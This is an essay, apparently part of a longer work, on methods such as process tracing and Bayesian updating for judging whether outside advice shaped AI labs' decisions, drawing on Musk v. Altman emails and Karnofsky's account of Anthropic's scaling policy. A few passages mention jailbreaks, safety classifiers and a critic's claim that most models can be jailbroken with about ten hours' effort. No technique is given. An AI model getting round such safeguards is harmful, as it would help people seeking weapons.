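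Anthropic's response is easier to date and explain. On 4 December its co-founder Jared Kaplan published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which gave the company's own figures on the proposed measure and offered to collaborate. Kaplan objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that labs could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results. The response addressed a named proposal within four days, so there is no real doubt about what prompted it, but that proposal came from a competitor. No lab has yet held back a model because of the proposal, so the only decision anyone could have influenced so far is the decision to publish it. Drafts and messages from the months before 30 November would show whose arguments Altman and Brockman had seen when they made that decision.

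## Testing a claim against internal documents

Messages of this kind from OpenAI's first years are public because Elon Musk, who co-founded the organisation and gave it much of its early money, later sued it. The case, *Musk v. Altman*, led to the release of emails, text messages and a private journal between 2024 and 2026. An investigator can use these to see what OpenAI's leaders had written to one another before an outsider's argument reached them, which public dates don't show. The usual method is process tracing, which political scientists also use to study lobbying.

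### Process tracing and Van Evera's tests

The investigator starts by writing down the claim, its strongest rivals, and whose mind or which decision is supposed to have changed. She then breaks the claim into steps. For an essay to change a lab's policy, somebody at the lab has to read it, come to believe something new because of it, and persuade whoever makes the decision. For each step, she lists the emails, drafts or minutes she would expect under each explanation, and estimates how likely they would be to survive and reach her. She should do this before she opens the files, since it is easy to fit a document to the explanation she prefers after reading it. Then she searches as hard for evidence of the rival explanations as for evidence of the claim, and weighs both what she finds and what she expected but did not find.

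Stephen Van Evera's *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997) sorts evidence by how certain we are to find it if a claim is true and how hard it would be to explain if the claim were false. Suppose the claim is that an essay changed the mind of Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and first research director.

- **Hoop test.** Sutskever must have met the essay's argument before he expressed the new view. If he had not, the claim is dead. If he had, it merely stays alive, because people read many essays that change nothing.
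- **Smoking-gun test.** A message in which he told a friend that the essay had changed his mind would nearly settle the matter. Few people write such messages, so failing to find one does the claim little harm.
- **Straw-in-the-wind test.** A quick and interested reply to the essay leans towards the claim, but a person who already agreed might also reply quickly.
- **Doubly decisive test.** If OpenAI had made its leaders record their opinions every week, the entries from before and after the essay arrived would either confirm the claim or finish it. Labs don't keep such records, and historians seldom have them either.

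Later writers, Andrew Bennett among them, pointed out that these four tests are regions on a continuous scale, and that Bayes' theorem supplies the scale. In its odds form the theorem is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how probable the claim is, compared with its rival, before we look at the evidence. The likelihood ratio, as with OpenAI's exit agreements, measures how strongly the evidence favours the claim over that rival. Odds of a to b correspond to a probability of a/(a + b), so odds of 1:3 mean 25 percent. Failing to find the evidence has a ratio too, which comes from the chances of not finding it under each explanation. With invented but reasonable probabilities, Van Evera's tests look like this:

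| Test | Chance of finding the evidence if the claim is true | Chance if the rival is true | Ratio if found | Ratio if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw-in-the-wind | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Hoop | 95% | 60% | 1.6 | 0.13 |
| Smoking-gun | 20% | 1% | 20 | 0.81 |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 1% | 95 | 0.05 |

Passing a hoop test supports a claim about as much as passing a straw-in-the-wind test does. People who defend a claim of influence by showing that the lab's staff had read the essay are usually presenting a passed hoop test as a smoking gun.

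### The essay that Musk forwarded

On 17 December 2015, six days after OpenAI announced its existence, the blogger Scott Alexander published *Should AI Be Open?* on Slate Star Codex, a blog with many readers in the safety community. OpenAI's founders were telling interviewers that they would spread AI technology as widely as possible, and Alexander argued that this could be dangerous.

On the morning of 2 January 2016, Musk received an email that congratulated him on landing a Falcon 9 rocket, said that open-sourcing AI would not "magically solve the safety problem", linked to Alexander's essay, and asked for his counter-arguments. Musk forwarded it six minutes later, at 8:18 Pacific time, to Sutskever, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. Sutskever replied at 9:06 that the essay was concerned with a hard takeoff, in which an AI's abilities shoot far beyond human ones in a short time. He wrote that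 if a safe AI was harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. As OpenAI got closer to building AI, he added, "it will make sense to start being less open". Musk replied "Yup" at 9:11.

Read by itself, the exchange looks as if an outside blogger influenced the lab. Within an hour of the blogger's essay arriving, the lab's leading scientist had written down a policy that agreed with it.

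OpenAI hid the sender's name when it published the exchange in March 2024, and the name is still blacked out in the compilation *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. The copy produced for the 2026 trial, which appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026), names the sender as Demis Hassabis, the head of the rival lab DeepMind. An outsider wrote the essay, but Hassabis added an argument of his own when he sent it. He may have been entirely sincere about the danger, though his employer also had a commercial interest in the question. According to Digitpatrox's *Google's AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk's head*, a repost of a Verge article, Brockman told Musk some months later that Google's policy staff feared OpenAI would persuade the public that closed AI was wrong.

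### Did the essay cause the view?

The claim to test is that the essay persuaded OpenAI's leaders that they should become less open. The rival explanation is that they already believed this, and the essay gave Sutskever an occasion to say so.

Three earlier messages support the rival explanation. On 24 June 2015, when OpenAI was still an idea, Altman proposed to Musk "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". Musk replied that he agreed on everything. In October, Altman suggested a Safety Board to act as the "second key" for releasing anything that could be dangerous, according to an exhibit that Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* describes. On 20 November he wrote, in an email that OpenAI (2024) published, that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety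 of humanity. Musk objected to other parts of that plan but not to this one.

The numbers that follow are illustrative, and another reader could choose different ones. Start with prior odds of 1:1.

We can give the quick reply a likelihood ratio of 2. If the essay had changed the leaders' minds, the chance of a statement like Sutskever's soon after it arrived might be 60 percent. If they already held the view, the chance of such a statement that morning might be 30 percent, since a challenge from a rival would probably have drawn it out. A ratio of 2 may be too high. Forty-eight minutes is not long to read an essay, give up a belief and write a reasoned answer, so the speed could mean that Sutskever had thought about the problem before. But the essay had been out for sixteen days, and he could have read it over Christmas and changed his mind then.

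Give the emails of June and November a ratio of 1/6, taken together. If the leaders already meant to hold some things back, we would expect to find messages like Altman's perhaps 60 percent of the time. If the idea only came to them with the essay, such messages should be rare, say 10 percent. Then:

1/1 × 2 × 1/6 = 1/3

The odds are 1:3 against the claim, which gives it a probability of 25 percent.

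Counting the two emails separately, at 1/6 each, would count Altman's opinion twice and wrongly lower the odds to 1:18, or about 5 percent. Once we know what he thought in June, it is not very surprising that he thought much the same in November. The October exhibit should hardly change the result either, because it also came from Altman and was about the same plan.

The ratio of 1/6 is the weakest part of the calculation. Altman wrote the earlier emails and Sutskever wrote the reply. Sutskever confirmed only on 11 December that he would leave Google for OpenAI, so Altman's plans from June are weak evidence of what Sutskever thought. Their ideas also differ. Altman wanted a check on releasing dangerous technology, whereas Sutskever said that OpenAI need not share its science at all once AI was close. Somebody who gives these points more weight might say that the earlier emails were 30 percent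 likely if the essay caused the view, instead of 10. The ratio is then 1/2 and the posterior odds are 1:1, so the evidence as a whole leaves the odds where they started.

Most of the disagreement therefore depends on whose view the claim is about. For Altman and Musk, the claim comes close to failing a hoop test, because one had proposed withholding some work six months before the essay existed and the other had agreed. For Sutskever, the claim remains open, and a note or message he wrote in the autumn of 2015 would do more to settle it than further argument about the January email.

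### When both explanations can be true

The calculation also assumes that exactly one of the two explanations is right. Sherry Zaks, in *Relationships Among Rivals* (2017), objected that process tracers routinely assume this, although mutually exclusive explanations are rare in social science. Her other types of relation (coincident, congruent and inclusive) cover explanations that can both be true, from causes that act separately to causes that depend on one another. She argues that evidence for one explanation counts against another only if the two exclude each other. An investigator who finds that commercial pressure pushed a lab towards a decision has therefore not yet shown that advice had no effect.

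This matters for the January exchange, because Sutskever could have held a loose opinion about dangerous releases and turned it into a general rule when he read the essay. The Bayesian process tracers Tasha Fairfield and Andrew Charman recommend writing the mixed explanation down as a separate hypothesis, so that the hypotheses exclude one another. Suppose there are three, with equal priors: the essay created the view, the view was already complete, or the essay sharpened an existing view. The first two keep their earlier probabilities. Under the mixed hypothesis, the quick reply has a probability of 60 percent, since the essay had some effect, and the earlier emails also have a probability of 60 percent, since the leaders already had part of the idea.

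| Hypothesis | Quick reply | Earlier emails | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The essay created the view | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 10% |
| The view was already complete | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 30% |
| The essay sharpened an existing view | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 60% |

The odds between the first two hypotheses are still 1:3, but the mixed hypothesis is now more probable than either. That seems about right, given how people usually take in an argument. We should also be a little suspicious, because such a flexible hypothesis tends to do well whatever the evidence. To justify the 60 percent, the mixed hypothesis needs a prediction of its own that could fail. One would be that Sutskever's opinion before 17 December was narrower than the one he gave on 2 January.

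The safety community might also have influenced OpenAI's leaders through the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A commenter on LessWrong's *OpenAI email archives from Musk v. Altman* says, without giving a source, that Musk and Altman had both read *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI, and had both met him in 2015. If this is true, Altman's caution in June could be partly due to Bostrom's influence, and the emails that count against the influence of Alexander's essay would not be evidence against Bostrom's.

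### A weaker claim

A much safer claim is that the essay prompted the first explicit statement in the now-public documents that OpenAI would become less open as AI drew nearer. The alternative is that Sutskever would have written the same thing that morning anyway. His reply is strong evidence that the essay prompted it, because it came in the same email thread, began with "The article", and set out the essay's argument before drawing the conclusion. Suppose we would expect such a reply 90 percent of the time if the essay had prompted the statement and 3 percent of the time if it had not. The likelihood ratio is then 30, which turns even odds into 30:1, or a probability of about 97 percent.

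Hassabis had asked for counter-arguments, and his request might have drawn a similar answer from OpenAI without any link, so he deserves part of the credit for prompting it. The word "first" would also no longer apply if somebody published an earlier message.

The weaker claim is also less interesting because it concerns a statement rather than a decision. In the same email, Sutskever called sharing everything "definitely the right strategy" for the short term and possibly the medium term, because it helped with recruitment. In March 2016, Brockman drafted an answer for a fact-checker at *Wired*. He wrote that OpenAI thought it best to give its research away for now, but that in the longer run it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. Musk approved the answer. It matches Sutskever's position, and Altman had already given the same reason in November.

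OpenAI eventually became much less open, and somebody could trace that back to January 2016, but only through a long chain of events. KTVU's *Live updates* from the trial report the defence's closing argument that OpenAI amended its founding certificate in 2022 to drop the open-source mission because it didn't want to speed up its competitors. Either a lab that feared a reckless race or an ordinary commercial company could give that reason.

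### What *Musk v. Altman* made public

Musk sued in early 2024, alleging that OpenAI had abandoned its mission. Within days, OpenAI published some of his old emails. *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans* (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024) reported that they were meant to show he had supported a for-profit company and much larger fundraising. More emails followed that December. By the time the trial opened in Oakland in April 2026, the lawyers also had text messages, notes of calls, sworn statements and Brockman's private journal. Musk, Altman and Brockman all testified.

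On 18 May nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had filed his suit too late. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims, and Musk said he would appeal. Goldman (2026) explains in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jurors did not rule on the merits, so the verdict doesn't prove what OpenAI's founders intended in 2015. A week earlier, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) had found no smoking-gun document so far, and quoted the judge's remark that the trial would depend on whom the jurors believed.

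These documents are still far better than what we have for any other lab's early years. Most were written during the events by people who did not expect strangers to read them. But lawyers chose them to win a case.

Brockman's notes of a September 2017 call show how much the choice of excerpt can matter. Musk's lawyers told the court that he had insisted OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) prints more of the notes, in which Musk asks how to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor" and is also some kind of corporation. The lawyers had left out the part of the sentence that hurt their case. They also quoted a 6 November 2017 journal entry in which Brockman concluded that he and Sutskever truly wanted a for-profit company. The fuller notes record Sutskever saying the same day that his preferences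 were "not set in stone".

OpenAI is no more neutral than Musk. It selected the longer passages, added its own emphasis, and left a gap in one of the extracts, but they still include Brockman's admission that Musk could "correctly" say they had not been honest with him in the end about still wanting a for-profit. OpenAI says this concerned a proposal that Brockman and Sutskever later rejected. Even if that is true, people seldom invent damaging things about themselves in a private journal, so the line should get a higher likelihood ratio than anything flattering Brockman said in court more than eight years later.

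OpenAI published the January exchange for a similar reason. It wanted to show that Musk had accepted less openness. Metz and Ghaffary quoted Sutskever's sentence about not sharing the science, but left out his qualification that sharing everything was right for the time being and didn't mention the essay. At the trial, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, OpenAI's lawyer brought up the "yup" again and asked whether Musk's own company, xAI, had open-sourced its advanced models. Neither side's case depended on who had influenced Sutskever, so the lawyers had little reason to ask. This selection probably also weakens the calculation above. OpenAI gained from publishing early messages about holding technology back, so they were more likely to surface under either explanation, which moves their ratio towards 1. Musk's lawyers had the opposite incentive, which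 provides some protection that a company's own archive would not.

Copies of documents also need checking. The compilation of emails gives the time of Hassabis's message in Central time (10:12) and the time Musk forwarded it in Pacific time (8:18), so a careless reader could conclude that Musk forwarded the email before he received it. In the reposted Verge article, Hassabis doubts that openness would solve "the AI problem", but the trial copy has "the safety problem". The difference matters because the word "safety" connects his email to the essay's subject.

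The exhibits sometimes mention outside influence explicitly, though usually at second or third hand. In September 2017 Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk and kept him informed about OpenAI, wrote to him about a conversation with Altman. According to Field, she said that Holden Karnofsky was "irked by the move to for-profit" and might have offered more money if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. OpenAI did stay a nonprofit until 2019, but the message is weak evidence that Karnofsky was the reason. It is Zilis's account of what Altman said Karnofsky thought, and Altman was negotiating with Musk at the time and had reason to make the nonprofit sound well funded. Those talks had also just broken down over Musk's demand for control, which explains the delay without Karnofsky. Any influence Karnofsky had would not have been purely informal, since he had joined OpenAI's board that year in connection with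 a large grant from Open Philanthropy.

### When missing evidence counts

People who doubt a claim of influence often point out that no document supports it. How strongly this counts against the claim depends on how likely such a document would be to exist, survive and reach the public if the claim were true.

Suppose a search would find a supporting document 80 percent of the time if the claim were true and 10 percent of the time if it were false. Finding nothing would then multiply the odds that the claim is true by 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, a large reduction. If the chances were 10 percent and 2 percent, the multiplier would be 0.9/0.98, or about 0.92, and an empty search would barely change the odds. Private persuasion between friends is usually much closer to the second case.

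In an exchange from the trial exhibits, dated 16 February 2018, Zilis urged Musk to find some way to slow Hassabis down and told Musk that he underestimated his ability to influence Hassabis. Musk's reply, quoted in PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*, was "Best to talk by phone about this later tonight." He added that he doubted he could do it in a meaningful way. If Zilis changed Musk's mind on that call, we should expect no email about it, so we can't learn anything from the lack of one. A year later Altman offered Musk some "mild Demis updates", and they discussed those by phone too. Zilis also passed on a rumour that some of Hassabis's colleagues met in a London coffee shop without their phones so that he could not find out what they said. The more sensitive the advice, the less we can learn from its absence from the documents. Redactions cause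 the same problem, because a blacked-out line might contain the missing evidence or an unrelated personal remark.

Missing evidence counts for more when a claim concerns a formal decision. Altman wrote in November 2015 that the requirement for board consent would go into OpenAI's bylaws and that the researchers' employment contracts would refer to it. Two days later Brockman told Musk which documents new recruits would receive, including an agreement on confidentiality and inventions. If OpenAI adopted the requirement and did not merely discuss it, it should therefore appear in the signed bylaws and contracts. Its absence from them would count heavily against the claim that OpenAI adopted it, because lawyers keep such papers and many people would have copies.

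The same reasoning applies to advice that is supposed to have changed a lab's spending, staffing or release dates, all of which leave records. Anyone who claims the advice worked but left no trace in those records has to explain what it changed.

### How evaluators handle policy influence

Charities and aid agencies have faced this problem for decades, because their funders want to know whether a campaign changed a law. Many of their evaluators use contribution analysis, which John Mayne, a Canadian evaluator, set out around 2001. Mayne asked whether a reasonable person would accept that a programme had contributed to a result, instead of trying to prove that it alone had produced the result. The evaluator states the question, writes a theory of change (the steps by which the programme was supposed to work and the assumptions behind each one), and gathers the evidence already available. The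 evaluator then writes a first "contribution story", looks for its weakest links and for other influences, collects more evidence on those points, and revises the story.

The method suits decisions with many causes, which include nearly every decision at a frontier lab. It also requires people to explain how their essay or dinner conversation was meant to influence the decision. But a skilful writer can produce a plausible contribution story for almost anything, and Mayne's steps include no standard for how strong the evidence must be.

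Barbara Befani and Gavin Stedman-Bryce tried to fix this in *Process Tracing and Bayesian Updating for Impact Evaluation* (2017), which applied the two methods together to a campaign for universal health care in Ghana. The campaigners had publicly disputed the official figures for how many people the national health insurance scheme covered, and the insurance authority later revised its count downwards. To test whether the campaign had contributed to the revision, the evaluators considered how probable each possible piece of evidence would be if the campaign had contributed and if it had not. They then updated their confidence in the claim accordingly, rather than collecting whatever seemed supportive. They also held a "contribution trial", in which people argued over the claim and the strength of the evidence for it.

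The procedure is a good defence against flattering evidence. An official might thank campaigners at a conference, but officials thank most people, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. An internal memo that adopted the campaigners' own way of counting would be much stronger evidence. A similar test would be harder at a lab in one respect, because a lab can change its mind about a model that nobody outside knew existed. Ghana's insurance authority had to publish its figure, so everybody could see that it had changed.

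### Are the probabilities just opinions?

An obvious objection is that the 60 percent and 10 percent above are made up. They are judgements, because no one has a sample of founding teams who received an essay from a rival, and a person who wants a particular answer can choose judgements that produce it. Precise figures can also make a guess seem more authoritative. Zaks raised related objections in *Updating Bayesian(s)* (2021), arguing that advocates of Bayesian process tracing had not shown that it improved on careful process tracing without the formal apparatus.

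Fairfield and Charman concede in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (2017) that researchers can't specify such probabilities unambiguously. They defend the exercise because it trains people to ask how well the rival explanation fits the evidence, and because it shows where two scholars disagree. A historian who writes that the January exchange "strongly suggests" the essay's influence relies on the same judgements as the calculation but doesn't state them, so her critics can't tell which one to dispute.

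Strong evidence also makes people's starting beliefs matter less. Take a sceptic whose prior odds are 1:4 and an enthusiast whose odds are 4:1. On the claim that the essay prompted Sutskever's statement, a likelihood ratio of 30 brings the sceptic to 88 percent and the enthusiast to 99, so they largely agree. On the claim that the essay caused the view, the combined ratio is 1/3, which leaves the sceptic at 8 percent and the enthusiast at 57, still far apart.

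The numbers are therefore useful mainly for finding out what to look for next, and I think critics and defenders could both accept this.

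## Interviews, memoirs and insider testimony

People who were present can often explain what they wanted, what they said aloud, and which options they dropped before anyone wrote them down. For instance, the emails from January 2016 don't settle whether Sutskever had read Alexander's essay before Hassabis sent it to Musk. Sutskever could clear up much of the doubt about that exchange by saying whether he had. Similarly, only Musk and Zilis can say whether she changed his mind about Hassabis.

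But Sutskever would be answering about a morning almost eleven years ago. People partly rebuild a memory each time they recall it, and they fill the gaps with what they have learned since. John Dean, who had been Richard Nixon's White House counsel, described his meetings with the president to the Senate in such detail that reporters called him a human tape recorder. *John Dean's Memory* (1981), by the psychologist Ulric Neisser, compared his account of a meeting on 15 September 1972 with the tape released later and found hardly a word of it accurate, although Dean was right that Nixon knew about the cover-up. Dean had also given himself a larger part in events than the tapes showed. A founder who remembers that an essay changed his mind could likewise be right that it mattered to him but wrong about when he read it or which decision followed.

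Hindsight also distorts testimony, because a disputed decision can look inevitable once it has worked. Loyalty to colleagues, the prospect of a lawsuit and concern for reputation affect what people are willing to say. Reputation can distort accounts in either direction. Oeri, Rinscheid and Kachi (2021), in *Lobbying Influence*, note that some organisations exaggerate their influence to look important, while others play it down to avoid a hostile reaction.

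Labs also have mixed motives when they say where an idea came from. Claiming an idea as its own makes a lab look inventive to investors and recruits, while crediting outsiders, as Anthropic credited METR, can make its policy look more trustworthy. The same degree of skepticism therefore doesn't suit every statement a lab makes about outside advice. It is more useful to ask what the lab stood to gain from giving or withholding credit when it made the statement.

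### Designing the interview

An interviewer should ask how Anthropic decided on its scaling policy and wait to see whether the witness mentions METR. Opening with how much METR influenced the policy tells the witness which answer the interviewer hopes for.

An unprompted mention of METR is stronger evidence that it mattered than agreement after the interviewer names it, as some invented numbers show. Suppose 70 percent of witnesses would mention METR unprompted if it had been important, and 15 percent would if it had not. An unprompted mention then has a likelihood ratio of about 4.7. If the interviewer names METR first, perhaps 95 percent would agree that it mattered if it did, and 70 percent would agree out of politeness if it didn't. Agreement then has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4.

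For Anthropic's policy, the questions might run in this order:

1. When did you first hear that the company might adopt a policy like this, and from whom?
2. What else did people consider doing?
3. Who was against it, and what were their reasons?
4. What would the company have done that autumn if the policy had fallen through?
5. Whose writing or advice from outside the company came up in these discussions?
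6. What part, if any, did METR play?

After each important answer, the interviewer should ask how the witness knows. Suppose a researcher and a manager both report that an essay persuaded the chief executive. If each watched it happen, and each report has a likelihood ratio of 3, together the reports raise even odds to 9:1, or 90 percent. If both heard the chief executive tell the story at the same staff meeting, their reports count as one source, and the probability is 75 percent.

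The best witnesses have nothing to gain from whether outsiders are found to have influenced the decision. Barnes and Karnofsky both have a record to defend, whereas an engineer who had to carry out the policy and has since left the industry has much less at stake. Few people at a lab are completely disinterested, so it helps to find witnesses whose interests conflict. People who argued against a decision often remember very well who pushed for it. They have no wish to flatter the outsiders, though they may exaggerate the outsiders' role to make the policy look imposed on the company.

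The interviewer should wait until after the first conversation to ask for dated records, such as calendar entries, messages to a spouse or notebook pages. She can then compare what the witness remembered with what the records show, and judge how far to trust the parts of the account that the records don't cover.

### Karnofsky on the policy he helped to design

Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* gives an unusually detailed insider's account of what a responsible scaling policy (RSP) did inside Anthropic. In his strongest claim, he says he believes that the company's models would not resist jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) as well as they do for a few dangerous uses without "something very much like the RSP". The main such use is helping novices make chemical or biological weapons.

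Karnofsky saw part of this himself. He started advising Anthropic about a year after it adopted the policy and reported to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying it out. He describes how much dull work robustness required across the company. Staff had to build classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers) into the company's products and keep them fast and cheap to run. They also had to answer customers whose harmless requests the classifiers had blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and get partners who served the models on other platforms to run the same classifiers. He also reports that when people proposed weakening a safeguard, somebody would often point out that the company would have to explain the change in its next public report. This is good evidence of how the policy worked, because he heard such remarks repeatedly in his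 job.

Other parts are inference. Karnofsky writes that researchers gave priority to Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's main screening method, largely because the policy created pressure for robustness. This is a claim about other people's motives, which the researchers could confirm or correct. His claim that Anthropic would otherwise have done less is a counterfactual, which nobody can observe. He supports it by arguing that robustness of this kind is an odd goal for a business. The argument has some force, since blocking harmless requests annoys paying customers. But a company might also want robustness because it fears the scandal of a customer making a weapon with its help, or expects a government to demand safeguards.

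Karnofsky's phrase "something very much like the RSP" matters for METR's share of the credit. If Anthropic would have written a similar policy without METR, Karnofsky could be right about the policy's effects even though METR made no difference to them. Suppose there was a 30 percent chance that Anthropic would have had no such policy without METR, and an 80 percent chance that its safeguards would then have been weaker. The chance that the safeguards depended on METR is the product, 24 percent.

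A critic who commented on the post doubted that the robustness matters much. He estimated that anyone could jailbreak basically every model with about ten hours of effort, which would hardly delay a serious attempt to build a biological weapon, but he admitted he had thought about the subject for only about five hours. Records of how long skilled testers needed to break each lab's models would be better evidence than either man's impression.

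Karnofsky reports that the policy had mixed effects on security. It led Anthropic to build up its security capacity faster, which he thinks was good. It also concentrated effort on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, and on limiting how fast data could leave the company's systems. He thinks the limits were a reasonable bet, but worries that the company neglected many small, unglamorous improvements that would have protected it against more kinds of attack. Staff disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it meant stopping a skilled employee with authorised access from stealing the weights, and others something easier, which Karnofsky says the company could probably have met without the data limits.

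He also criticises his own design. In 2023 he helped set goals by asking what would make the risk low, assuming that companies would push back against anything they couldn't achieve. He says the later goals proved so far out of reach that they created no urgency. He also says they created enormous pressure to declare that models lacked the dangerous capabilities, because admitting otherwise would have obliged Anthropic to stop. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable judgements as a result.

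These admissions deserve less extra weight than the one in Brockman's journal, because Karnofsky was explaining why Anthropic should replace the old policy, and its faults supported his case. His most convincing admission is instead that he is "pretty uncertain" whether the robustness was worth the energy it took. He concedes in a footnote that the researchers might have done something better with their time. This weakens the only clear success he claims for the old policy without supporting the new one.

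The same critic complained bitterly about other people at Anthropic but found Karnofsky's statements on these policies clear and consistent over the years. That praise counts for a good deal because it comes from an opponent. The critic also reported being told by Anthropic employees, on more than a dozen occasions, that the company could not back out of the policy. Karnofsky thinks the policy worked mostly because everyone knew that the leadership had publicly declared a goal and would be embarrassed to miss it. But if the engineers really believed that missing the goal would halt the company's models, fear of a halt may have mattered more than embarrassment. Interviews with those engineers could show which mattered more, which would help predict whether the 2026 version, which has no such threat, will work as well.

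### Altman on Yudkowsky

Altman's post of 3 February 2023 is valuable testimony, but its tone makes it less than ideal. Altman, a founder of OpenAI, named Yudkowsky, an outsider, as critical in the decision to start it. He did so unprompted and gave up some of his own credit. *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023) reports that Altman also suggested Yudkowsky might someday deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this, and that the post could be read as trolling. The article sets it beside Yudkowsky's recollection that he cried by himself late at night after the founding of OpenAI. Yudkowsky told that story on a podcast released on 20 February, so Altman cannot have been answering it, but he already knew what Yudkowsky thought of companies like his.

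Altman's tease could still be true, and it would not have worked if nobody had found it at all plausible. But Altman had a reason to exaggerate. If the man most frightened of AGI did more than anyone to bring it about, his warnings look rather foolish, and the companies are no longer the only ones to blame. The wording that Smoking Robot reproduces is also casual, starting with "IMO" and ending with "etc.", and Altman was not weighing causes.

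He was also in a position to know only some of what he asserted. He could speak with authority about his own interest in AGI and report what other founders had told him about theirs, but Musk, Brockman and Sutskever would each be a better witness to their own. DeepMind's founders and their investors are the people to ask about whether Yudkowsky helped the company get funding.

Altman gave a different reason at the time. In an email to Musk on 25 May 2015, published in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he wrote that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a Manhattan Project for AI under Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran. A month later he added that safety should be "a first-class requirement". Google was still a concern in February 2016, when Musk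 told Brockman that DeepMind, which Google had bought two years earlier, was causing him "extreme mental stress".

An email from the time is normally better evidence than a post written nearly eight years later, but in this one Altman was pitching to a man well known for disliking Google's position in AI. He had every reason to stress Google over any other motives he had. In the email, he also explains why he wanted to start a lab in 2015, whereas the post is about how he and others came to take AGI seriously. Someone who had never taken AGI seriously would not have minded Google building it first. Altman opens the email by asking whether anyone could stop AI, a question Yudkowsky's circle had been asking for years, although Bostrom's readers were asking it too.

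Contact between Altman and that circle is easy to show. In his March 2015 blog post *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman thanked several people for reading drafts, including Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran Yudkowsky's research institute.

Rough probabilities can help compare the claim that Yudkowsky's influence was critical with the claim that he was one influence among many. The probability of Altman making his public statement might be 30 percent under the first claim and 10 percent under the second, since he might enjoy teasing a critic in either case. That gives a ratio of 3. The probability of the email about Google might be 70 percent under the first claim and 80 percent under the second, a ratio of about 0.9. Together, these ratios turn even odds into about 2.6:1, or a 72 percent probability that Yudkowsky's influence was critical. Most of that shift depends on how seriously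 one takes Altman's post, and the email hardly changes it. A statement from Brockman or Sutskever that named Yudkowsky without prompting would support the claim more than any closer reading of Altman's words.

### Three books

Journalists have already done some of this interviewing. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* and Keach Hagey's *The Optimist*, both published in May 2025, cover Altman and OpenAI. Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026) covers Hassabis and DeepMind.

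Hao conducted more than 300 interviews with about 260 people, including over 90 current or former OpenAI staff, and had a large collection of messages and documents. OpenAI gave her little help; it let her spend three days in its office in 2019, but disliked the article that followed and refused to speak to her for three years. Her book is therefore strong on disputes the leadership would have preferred to keep quiet. Its likely weakness is that people who talk to a reporter against their employer's wishes are often unhappy with that employer.

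Hagey conducted more than 250 interviews, including with Altman and his family, friends and business partners, so she could question him directly and check his answers against theirs. But where her account of Altman's motives in 2015 comes from Altman, it doesn't independently confirm his 2023 post, because both are his own testimony, and what he told her came two years later.

Mallaby interviewed Hassabis at length, and a subject who gives a biographer that much time strongly influences which episodes seem important and how they look. But Hassabis is a better witness than Altman for the part of Altman's claim about DeepMind's early fundraising, because he took part in it and Altman did not. He also gains little by crediting Yudkowsky with a role in it.

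None of the three books was written to test informal outside influence, and a decisive meeting tends to make a better story than a slow change of opinion. A reader who wants to use one of them as evidence should start with the endnotes and, for each claim of influence, work out who could have known it and whether that person is among the sources. Quoted dialogue deserves particular suspicion unless someone took notes, for the reasons Dean's testimony shows. When two books tell the same anecdote, both accounts may come from the same person.

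### Reputation and results

A survey can ask hundreds of people the same question, which reduces the effect of any one person's vanity or grudge. Political scientists have surveyed lobbyists this way for decades without agreeing on how to define influence. In *Studying Preference Attainment using Spatial Models*, Vannoni (2026) counts tens of definitions, though he thinks scholars have recently converged on preference attainment.

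Oeri, Rinscheid and Kachi surveyed 312 organisations with a stake in Swiss energy policy and combined the answers with documents from several government consultations. They compared three measures for each organisation: its own estimate of its influence, its reputation for influence among others, and its preference attainment. The first two showed signs of being correlated, while preference attainment seemed to measure something entirely different.

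The difference was clearest with money. Organisations with larger political budgets rated their own influence higher, and others rated it higher too, but they got less of what they wanted. All three relationships were statistically significant. A group can therefore have a stronger reputation for influence than others and still get less of what it wants. The money wasn't necessarily wasted, since rich organisations may take on harder fights, and Oeri and colleagues point out that a lobbyist who prevents something even worse has had influence without reaching her goal. They also warn that reputation tends to reflect visible activity, such as advertising, more than private conversations with decision-makers.

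The same thing could easily happen at a lab. If asked who outside the company shaped its safety policy, staff would probably name famous writers, large funders and organisations with well-known reports. They might never have heard of the friend who talked the head of research out of a plan over dinner. Interviewing more staff would not help, because they would all be missing the same information.

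Knowing the right people doesn't guarantee influence either. *Party Collaboration as a Route to Advocacy Success?*, which used a survey of 478 advocates about 50 policy issues in five countries, found that those who worked with political parties did not get more of what they wanted. Someone who cites her friendships at Anthropic as evidence that she influenced it would also need to show that they affected a decision.

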